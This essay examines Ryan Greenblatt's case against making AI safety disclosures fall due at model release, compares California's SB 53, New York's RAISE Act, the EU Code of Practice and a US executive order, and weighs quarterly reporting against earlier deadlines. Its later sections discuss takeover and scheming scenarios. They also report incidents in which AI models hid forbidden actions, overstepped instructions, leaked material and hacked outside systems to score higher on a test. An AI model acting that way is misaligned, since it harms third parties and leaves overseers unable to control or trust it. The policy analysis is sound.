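# Ryan Greenblatt's case against tying safety requirements to AI model releases

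## What it means to tie a safety requirement to a model release

A transparency requirement is a rule, or a voluntary norm, that an AI company must disclose specified safety information. Each requirement needs a trigger, the event or date that makes it fall due, and this is usually the release of a new model. In his essay "Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides" (27 August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies should not have to meet such requirements before each release. He expects this would lead to rushed work and too little attention to the models companies use internally. He would prefer a regular schedule, such as quarterly reports.

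The essay is mainly about disclosure, but Greenblatt means the question to cover other safety requirements too, including what companies do voluntarily. He counts a requirement as tied to release only when the company cannot release the model until it has met the requirement. A report due within a month after release doesn't count, because the release date sets the deadline but the company can release the model before finishing the report.

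### From training to release

A company trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations to adjust its weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing to decide which models a rule covers. The state laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that this measure is attractive because a company can calculate the amount and knows it before training starts. De Mooy also points out that the threshold is only a screen, since additional training that takes little computing can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

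The company's own staff then start to use the model, for example to write code or do AI research. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model. Training and internal deployment can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Staff may also work with a version that no customer ever gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to alter experimental code or launch training runs.

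Researchers disagree about which models count as internally deployed. Kwon and Casper include only models that a company makes available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues think this definition is too narrow, because a model sold to the public may also do safety-critical work inside the company. They look instead at whether the model performs "privileged tasks", such as generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. If a reporting rule for internally deployed models used Kwon and Casper's definition, it would stop covering a model on the day customers got it, even though the model's work inside the company continued.

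Release, or external deployment, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. It can be hard to say exactly when this happens, because the company may let in a few outsiders before the general public, such as independent evaluators, a government agency or selected customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for instance, went through a two-week restricted rollout in the summer of 2026, according to De Mooy. California's statute has a workable definition, under which a company "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. On a plain reading, a company can give its model to outside testers without deploying it, but it has deployed the model once a handful of customers are using it for their own work, even if the general public has to wait.

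General release comes next, along with the system card (or model card), the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies were running pre-release tests and publishing these cards before any of the laws below existed. Anyone who wanted a new disclosure could therefore ask companies to add it to a document they were already publishing, which Greenblatt grants is much easier than creating a new process.

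Release also has practical advantages as a trigger. Outsiders can see that it has happened and look for the card. They can also compare the card with a reasonably fixed model, because customers want a version that doesn't change. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems lack both advantages, since companies can retrain and recombine them continuously, and no user reports or press coverage alert a regulator to them. They trace the habit of tying requirements to release back to the regulation of ordinary products, where development ends before sale begins and obligations begin when the product enters the market.

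### What the rules require, and when

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025, is the most influential law so far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind it. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and allowing harm if they wait, so the statute lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state some power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

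The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties are set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and have been in force since 1 January 2026.

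One of them is tied to release in the way Greenblatt has in mind. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. A smaller company's report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

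A company that puts all this in its system card has complied. The statute thus makes the existing custom law, including its deadline. It also lets each large developer partly determine when a new report is required, because the developer describes in its own published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need one.

SB 53 has a separate duty for internal use, which follows a regular schedule. A large frontier developer must summarise any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill included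 risk assessments for internally used models in its public disclosure requirements, but an amendment removed them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

How much the state learns this way depends a good deal on the company. The company must summarise its assessments, and its own framework governs how it assesses risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the office gets summaries without the underlying test data, and that the statute provides no independent way to verify them. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that nobody has defined "extensively".

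Some deadlines in SB 53 are not tied to releases or quarters. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents during internal use count, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can qualify without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies can also commit themselves to schedules, as Anthropic has done in the third version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

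New York's RAISE Act started out rather different from California's law but has moved closer to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's definition of "deploy", thresholds and requirements for the report due at release almost word for word. It also requires internal-use summaries every three months by default, as California does. But a New York developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas a California developer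 only has to notify the state. New York also allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The RAISE Act has another condition that applies whether or not a model is released. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or the model changes owner. The filing is closer to an entry in a company register than to a safety report, and Kwon and Casper caution that it identifies developers but not their internal systems. Registration opened in November 2026, with fines under the Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's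 *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

In Europe the obligations come from the EU's AI Act, whose provisions on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice sets out how signatories can meet them. For the most capable models, signatories write a detailed model report when they place the model on the market, so release is again the trigger. But the report also covers earlier use. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's Measure 7.1, which requires the report to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models.

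Models that never reach the market are a harder case. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used solely for scientific research. But the main document about an internal system is the company's general Safety and Security Framework, and there is no detailed report on the particular model. Signatories must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

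The US federal arrangement concerns access to models more than disclosure about them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to designate some models as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". This access comes before the limited release to partners, and so possibly well before public release, though commentators often shorten the provision to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

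How this works in practice is hard to establish. De Mooy reports that by 5 August 2026 the White House was saying it would keep the framework secret, and that the GPT-5.6 rollout had left it unclear when the 30 days start and what happens when they run out.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | No |
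| SB 53: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Regulator, in confidence | Yes |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027): transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | No |
| RAISE Act: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to | Regulator, in confidence | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice: model report | Placing the model on the market | Regulator | Not by itself; the company's general framework is the main document |
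| Executive Order 14409: government access (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | Federal government | Yes, if the company plans to release them |

Some of this may soon change. The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced expert recommendations for a larger revision on 18 November. These proposals would require companies to undergo independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors. The legislature would have to turn them into law.

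## Greenblatt's argument and the schedule he proposes

AI companies are often in a great hurry to release their models, and a release already involves a lot of work. Greenblatt argues that if a company can't release a model until it has finished a safety document, staff will come under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if the quality suffers. He also expects this to waste safety researchers' time, because they would have to do the work in a short period.

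This argument assumes that a company will keep its release date and accept a weaker risk assessment. The opposite could happen if the company's leaders were willing to postpone a release over a weak assessment, or if an outside reviewer could reject one. Under California's SB 53, a developer that has published its transparency report doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. A quarterly report also has a deadline, but missing it doesn't delay a product, so the people writing it are more likely to get another week. For the same reason, a company might find a quarterly report easier to neglect.

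A company short of time can also lower the requirement. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of doing this in May 2025. About a week before announcing its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor.

Greenblatt next argues that most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have very likely been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. A disclosure just before release therefore comes late, and he doesn't think meeting that exact deadline matters much. He also worries that a release deadline misleads people by suggesting that a model is safe until its release. Even people who know better might act as if this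 were true if their safety procedures are all tied to releases.

The claim about risk and the claim about attention are separate, and either could be true without the other. Where the risk arises is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the threat. For example, customers can't misuse a model before they get access to it, but a model can be stolen or misbehave before its release. The claim about attention is a guess about psychology, and Greenblatt offers no evidence for it. In a footnote, he limits the claim about risk to the period before AI has large economic effects or contributes to an obvious military build-up. He says the approach could change after that, and that disclosure rules would matter less if AI were having massive and obvious effects on the outside world.

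His remaining objection is that tying disclosure rules to releases makes it awkward to ask for anything about models that companies release much later or never. Greenblatt thinks this matters most when the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best released one, is very large. By one of his measures, that means a lead of more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress. He would be especially concerned if the internal models were also very capable in absolute terms, for instance if engineers at AI companies mostly managed teams of AI agents. Companies might open up such a gap by becoming more secretive or by using AI to automate their own research.

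This objection depends on the gap being a realistic prospect, but the gap doesn't have to exist already. One reader of the essay added that the rule could widen the gap, since having to assess a model before release might discourage a company from releasing it at all.

### Quarterly reports and a rule for unreleased models

Greenblatt would like companies to publish the required information every quarter. His second choice is to let them publish it within some period after each release, such as a month. He thinks either would be substantially better than requiring publication before release.

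Greenblatt would ideally add a rule for unreleased models. If a company has used a model internally for longer than some set period, and the model is "non-trivially more capable" than anything the company has released, the next quarterly report would have to cover it. He deliberately sets the bar low. He considered a rule covering only models far more capable than released ones, the ones that worry him most, but he thinks this would be hard to define and easy for a company to interpret loosely without blatantly breaking it. He also considered requiring disclosure soon after any model crosses a danger threshold, but companies' existing thresholds are too coarse, and better ones are hard to work out in advance.

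Greenblatt suggests two ways to make the rule less burdensome. Lawmakers could apply it only above some absolute level of capability, provided they trust whoever measures that level. They could also let companies publish after a delay, so that companies have time to decide what to disclose and are less likely to have to reveal an upcoming product. He would probably accept a delay of a few months, unless AI progress had become dramatically faster.

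While progress remains moderate, Greenblatt opposes requiring disclosure before internal use begins, even if most of the risk lies in internal use. Such a rule would make the rush worse, since staff would be waiting for the document before they could use the model. Its details would also get harder to specify as companies' processes for training and internal use grow more complex. Companies would resist publishing information about unreleased models, particularly if their competitors didn't have to. He expects less resistance to a narrower rule that covers only the cases where an unreleased model matters most.

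If AI greatly accelerated AI research, Greenblatt would want reports more often than every quarter and would no longer accept a publication delay of several months. He doesn't endorse disclosure before internal use in that situation, though he limits his objections to the time before it arises.

### Illustration: when the public learns of a model

Suppose a company has a model that is clearly better than anything it has released before. It starts using the model internally on 1 February and releases it on 1 May. Quarterly reports come out on the last day of each quarter. These dates are invented, and so are the 30-day and 90-day periods below, because Greenblatt doesn't specify one. The table shows the latest date the public would learn about the model's safety under each rule.

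| When the company must disclose | Model released on 1 May | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | 1 February | 1 February |
| Before release | 1 May | Never |
| Within a month after release | 1 June | Never |
| Quarterly, released models only | 30 June | Never |
| Quarterly, plus models used internally for over 30 days | 31 March | 31 March |
| Quarterly, plus models used internally for over 90 days | 30 June | 30 June |

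A quarterly report covering only released models would reach the public two months later than a document the company had to publish before release. Greenblatt's preferred schedule brings disclosure forward only if it includes the rule for unreleased models and the set period is short. Staff will have used this model for 58 days by 31 March, so a 30-day rule would cover it but a 90-day rule would not. If the company were also allowed to delay publication by three months, the report under the 30-day rule could slip to 30 June, well after the release.

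In practice, internal use can last less than three months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the public announcement. If a company used a model internally for exactly six weeks, a quarter would end during that period a little less than half the time. Otherwise, the model would be public before a quarterly report could cover it.

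### The safety buffer

Greenblatt accepts that under his schedule, as under a release deadline, a company may run a risk with a model before disclosing anything about it. He says a scheduled report in effect uses results from an earlier model as evidence about the safety of a later one. If a company reports on its models in March and its staff are using a better one in May, the public has to rely on the March findings until the next report.

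Greenblatt thinks this is fine on two conditions. Progress must be slow and continuous enough for the older model to be a good guide to the newer one, and the company must have a safety buffer, meaning safeguards strong enough for models more capable than today's. He suggests that safeguards should be adequate for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six. If progress became much faster, companies couldn't maintain this buffer, so he would want more frequent reports.

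The size of the buffer depends on how much AI models are expected to improve between one assessment and the next report. Suppose that gap is four months, a quarter plus a month for writing. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 4.7 points in four months (14 ÷ 3), so the company's safeguards would have to be adequate for a model about 4.7 points above the one it assessed. The six months that Greenblatt would ideally like would mean a buffer of about 7 points.

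Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous record of 169. So this one release would have slightly exceeded the four-month buffer but stayed within the six-month one.

But the previous record belonged to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and a company's safeguards have to keep up with its own models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put the previous Fable model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 164. That is about 10 points below Fable 5.2, though the gap is approximate because Epoch revises its scores. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5.5, which was probably stronger than Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 was therefore probably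 between 5 and 10 points above Anthropic's best earlier model. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 when Anthropic released it on 9 June, so the Fable models gained about 11.5 points in five months, twice what the trend would suggest. If Anthropic had set a six-month buffer of 7 points above Fable 5 in June, it would have been too small by November.

The average trend is in any case too low a standard if safeguards should cover any model a company has a reasonable chance of training. For mid-November, Epoch AI's trend put the best score at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Four months earlier, the trend was at about 163. A company with a model at that level would have needed a buffer of about 11 points to cover the top of the range, more than twice the 4.7 points based on the average trend.

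These results don't directly show which safeguards a model needs, because the index measures general ability, and a model could improve only slightly overall while becoming much better at hacking. One large jump also doesn't mean that progress has stopped being continuous. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

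### The precedent in Anthropic's policy

Greenblatt says in a footnote that version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, effectively worked this way already. As he describes it, Anthropic had to strengthen its security only once it had determined that a model had reached a certain level of capability, and it had to determine this only before release. In principle, though, the security mattered as soon as the model was trained. He thinks this was acceptable as long as there was effectively a buffer, so that the stronger security would be in place before lacking it became very dangerous.

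The actual rule was slightly different, because the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when he wrote tied full assessments to growth in capability. Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment when a model showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, over the last model it had fully assessed. It also had to do so once six months of other improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, had accumulated. At the rates of progress that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a fourfold increase would take roughly five to seven months, depending on whether one counts improvements made after the main training run.

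Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month, so staff could still be using a model for weeks before the company knew which safeguards the model needed. Greenblatt's general point about the buffer holds. Publication did depend on release, because Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model. If it decided not to deploy one publicly, it expected to share the details with the US government instead.

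The policy's history also gives some reason to be wary of quarterly deadlines. Anthropic originally required full assessments every three months, but changed this to every six in October 2024 after finding that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Fixed deadlines can evidently lead to hasty work too, though this doesn't refute Greenblatt, because a quarterly report doesn't have to involve a full new round of tests.

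In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules, explaining that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how far below a danger threshold its models should stay. Greenblatt's buffer is defined by time, but a company would have much the same trouble predicting which safeguards would still be adequate in six months.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

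In a companion essay, Greenblatt says he would prefer companies to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, while a risk report compiles the evidence on the current and near-future catastrophic risk from everything the company is doing. This preference fits his view about timing, because a company can write a risk report at any time, whereas it would usually write a safety case when it has a new system.

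The report would cover how well the company had kept its commitments, and any incidents, including misbehaviour by models, security breaches and mistakes that could matter more later. It would include interviews with employees about the risks they see, and list the dangers that the company lacked the evidence to rule out. Greenblatt wants the report to give readers all the significant non-public information that bears on the level of risk, though it needn't estimate that level itself.

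Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report. They would also check whether the company had followed a published policy on what it may redact, and say publicly if it had removed important evidence. Ideally, outsiders working inside the company with the same access as employees would write the report.

Greenblatt prefers this to a safety case for several reasons. He doesn't expect companies to produce safety cases that hold up against the risks he most worries about, so he expects most of the useful information to be in the underlying evidence. He thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will distort their judgment, especially if the company would carry on even if they failed. He also thinks it isn't enough to check whether a company has complied with its safety policy, because the existing policies are weak and vague.

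Greenblatt himself raises a serious objection, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and a company that can't show its model is safe shouldn't go ahead. Evidence is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Under these conditions, people who ask for a safety case may conclude that the company can't argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, but if they ask for evidence of risk, they may find nothing compelling and take that as permission to continue.

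Greenblatt agrees about where the burden lies. But he predicts that in practice companies would write bad safety cases, and that pointing this out wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action. Employees might also become less likely to look for evidence of risk. He still thinks companies should say when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety, and that outsiders should call that situation unacceptable. A company could also include a safety case in the risk report, where the reviewers could criticise it.

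If his prediction is right, a risk report at least leaves the public better informed. But he concedes that a company would be under pressure to play down its problems in a risk report too. And if the report doesn't have to reach a conclusion, nobody has a clear point at which to tell the company to stop.

A full report with outside review would be expensive, and Greenblatt is open to phasing it in. He is sympathetic to waiting until AI can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster, or until it would be a reasonable hire for some entry-level technical jobs of 2024. He is also sympathetic to starting as soon as companies can't confidently rule out catastrophic risks, which he thought was already the case in 2025. Either way, he wanted companies to begin trials immediately, so they would have some practice before anyone had to rely on the reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*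 (2026) has since included a section on risk reports, with provisions on timing and external review.

Somebody has to set up and maintain a process like this, whereas companies already publish system cards. Greenblatt predicts that, by default, people will keep adding requirements to the release process and companies will keep pressing their safety staff to rush through them. He doesn't say this is necessarily a mistake, since it may be too hard to establish any other process. He asks only that people who choose this approach be aware of its drawbacks.

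## The rival deadlines and where the risk arises

There are three alternatives to Greenblatt's quarterly schedule. Companies could keep meeting safety requirements before release, or they could meet them earlier, before staff start using a model. They could also delay releases only if they slow development too. Much of the disagreement is about whether most of the catastrophic risk arises inside the companies.

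### Keeping release as the gate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been a prominent defender of requirements tied to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic "has long advocated for risk assessment requirements on commercially released models" (Amodei, 2026), though he no longer thinks these requirements are enough on their own. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, criticises the focus on release but still calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure". Such testing can stop outsiders from using a company's model for cybercrime or for help with weapons of mass destruction.

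A release is easy to see, and it gives a regulator leverage because holding back a new product delays revenue the company wants. Unless somebody steals the model, outsiders also can't misuse it until they have access.

The argument is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download them and train away the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If customers instead use the model on the company's own servers, the company can correct a mistake more easily because, as METR points out, it can cut off access.

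Greenblatt replies that the work will be rushed and that staff have probably been using the model for some time. This is a better argument against requiring documents before release than against requiring safeguards. If a company publishes its risk assessment a month after release, readers wait a month for it, but installing filters against bioweapons questions a month late gives outsiders a month of unfiltered access. Greenblatt designed his alternatives for disclosure, and his post doesn't discuss downloadable weights. One could accept his schedule for reports and still insist on safeguards before release.

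### Acting before internal use

METR published the basic case for an earlier deadline, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, on 17 January 2025. With cars, toys and medicines, the main danger is to the consumer, so it makes sense to test them before sale. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while the company merely possesses it or uses it internally. Someone could steal it, or employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying their weights out of the company, and this could start during training. METR compares AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work.

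METR wants companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asks them to forecast their next models' capabilities and publish their policies for managing risks from development and internal use, and it wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Its reasoning implies an even earlier deadline for security, because a company can stop using a model or withdraw it from sale, but the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

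In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, describe in more detail two ways things could go wrong. In the first, a company automates AI research, or even safety research, using a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This work gives the system access to more and more resources, and nobody notices what it is doing with them. In the second, AI speeds up research so much inside one company that the company gains power outsiders can neither see nor check, and democratic institutions suffer. The researchers think companies may increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because whoever is ahead in automating AI research can use the lead to get further ahead.

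These scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about internal deployment. They recommend testing for scheming before internal use and limiting who may use the most advanced systems. They also propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published two relevant reports. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney focus on sophisticated attackers such as foreign states. They argue that AI companies' security is probably not good enough to stop such attackers, and want the US government to evaluate internal models and give companies intelligence support. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from 2026, recommends that whenever a company deploys a substantially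 more capable or riskier model internally, it write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. The report could generally cover just the most capable or riskiest internal model, and the company would share information about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

Greenblatt's objections to a deadline before internal use apply to this position. Confidentiality would largely overcome companies' reluctance to reveal unreleased models, since competitors wouldn't see the reports, but it wouldn't give staff any more time. METR's minimum fits his schedule more easily, because a company could test a model before its staff use it widely and put the results in the next quarterly report.

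Amodei now wants the law to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal that companies complete risk assessments "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Amodei would also let the government block both releases and internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports both ideas, though he expects the government's decisions to involve contested judgment calls.

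### Releasing sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, starts from a simplified story of how an AI might take over. A company uses a model internally for AI research and builds a more capable successor, which it then releases. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on AI research and the cycle repeats.

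In this story the catastrophe happens after a release, but a safety check just before release may come too late, because the model that did the research has already determined the successor's goals. The successor might be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. Even if none of this happened, it would be so useful that competition would push the company to release it.

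Delaying a release also has drawbacks. The public and governments find out later what AI can do, fewer people have access to the most capable models, and outside researchers can't use them to work on safety. Greenblatt guesses that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a release, and tentatively recommends against delaying one unless the company also slows development and internal use. He goes further in a footnote about models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, saying that companies would ideally release them before using them for AI research internally.

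Greenblatt concedes that delaying releases is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term, and is likely but not certainly bad in the long term. He also grants that defending against biological attacks is probably harder than defending against hacking, although it is easier to make a model refuse biological requests without hindering defenders. He thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that competitors use the model to speed up their own AI research. Delaying releases might also be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

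Greenblatt's essay came out about ten months before the post and contains no direct reply to it. He commented on a draft of the post, but that doesn't mean he endorses it. His schedule of quarterly reports is at least compatible with the post's position, because it never holds up a release. He also shares the worry about a large gap between internal and public models. They differ mainly in how to respond to this gap, since Greenblatt wants companies to disclose more about their internal models, while the preferred remedy in the post is to let the public use them.

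The post lists California's SB 53 among the rules that could delay releases. This is one of its weaker examples, because SB 53 requires a report that the large companies were mostly publishing anyway. The actual delays the post cites came from Anthropic's own decision to hold Mythos back and from government restrictions such as those on GPT-5.6. Requiring a model to pass a test would be much more likely to widen the gap than requiring a company to publish a document.

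### Incidents inside the companies

When Greenblatt wrote, the claim that most risk is internal rested largely on scenarios. There is now some direct evidence, and the most detailed comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Early in the model's training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be unusually capable. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable, but this time it first held a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model. Employees ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic made the model available internally on 24 February 2026.

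A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all involving early versions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). One version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent. When a researcher asked another version to stop a single test, it shut down similar tests belonging to other people. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did things they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them.

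Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from these early versions when it first deployed them internally. Its automated tests couldn't easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble occurred. The short review also encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures, and it missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. The company still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It judged that the risk had been manageable, but called the surprise "a concerning precedent".

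Anthropic also published a separate assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), of the danger from the model's own actions. It sets aside dangers that depend on outside use, because the model was not on general release. The remaining dangers are mostly internal. The model might undermine safety research, plant flaws in the company's code, corrupt the training data of later models or escape. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

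The Mythos case strengthens the argument for paying attention to internal use, but it also shows that a check just before internal use may catch little. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that tests before deployment remain necessary but can't be the main means of control. They would put more weight on widening access in stages, monitoring models in use and repeatedly renewing permission to use them.

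OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it built to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff began using the model on a limited, monitored basis, and it misbehaved in ways the existing tests hadn't captured, including publishing its results outside the company despite instructions not to. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in several weeks.

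At least one incident harmed outsiders. An OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This happened without any customer misusing the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training. Fortune (2026) reported that a wave of such incidents led more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies to sign an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

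These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, and so far, misuse by outsiders seems to cause harm much more often. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in attacks using available AI models. Attackers could get these models because someone had released them.

Greenblatt's claim is about total risk, though, and a rare catastrophe can outweigh many ordinary attacks. To use invented numbers, suppose outsiders carry out 1,000 attacks a year costing $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. If internal use also carries a 1% annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times as much. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is only $100 million, a tenth as much. Counting incidents therefore can't show which risk is larger, because the answer depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet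 estimate with any precision.

Misuse by outsiders could also be catastrophic, for example if a released model helped someone make a biological weapon. So the best deadline depends on the danger. Safeguards against misuse by customers have to be ready by release, whereas security against theft has to be ready as soon as the weights exist. If the main danger is a model sabotaging AI research, a company has to act before giving it that work and keep monitoring it afterwards. The incidents of 2026 show that internal risk is real and that tests can miss it, but they don't show that it makes up most of the total risk.

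### How far ahead the internal models are

The dates for Mythos give a rough measure of the gap between internal and public access. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, about 105 days, or 15 weeks, after staff had the early version.

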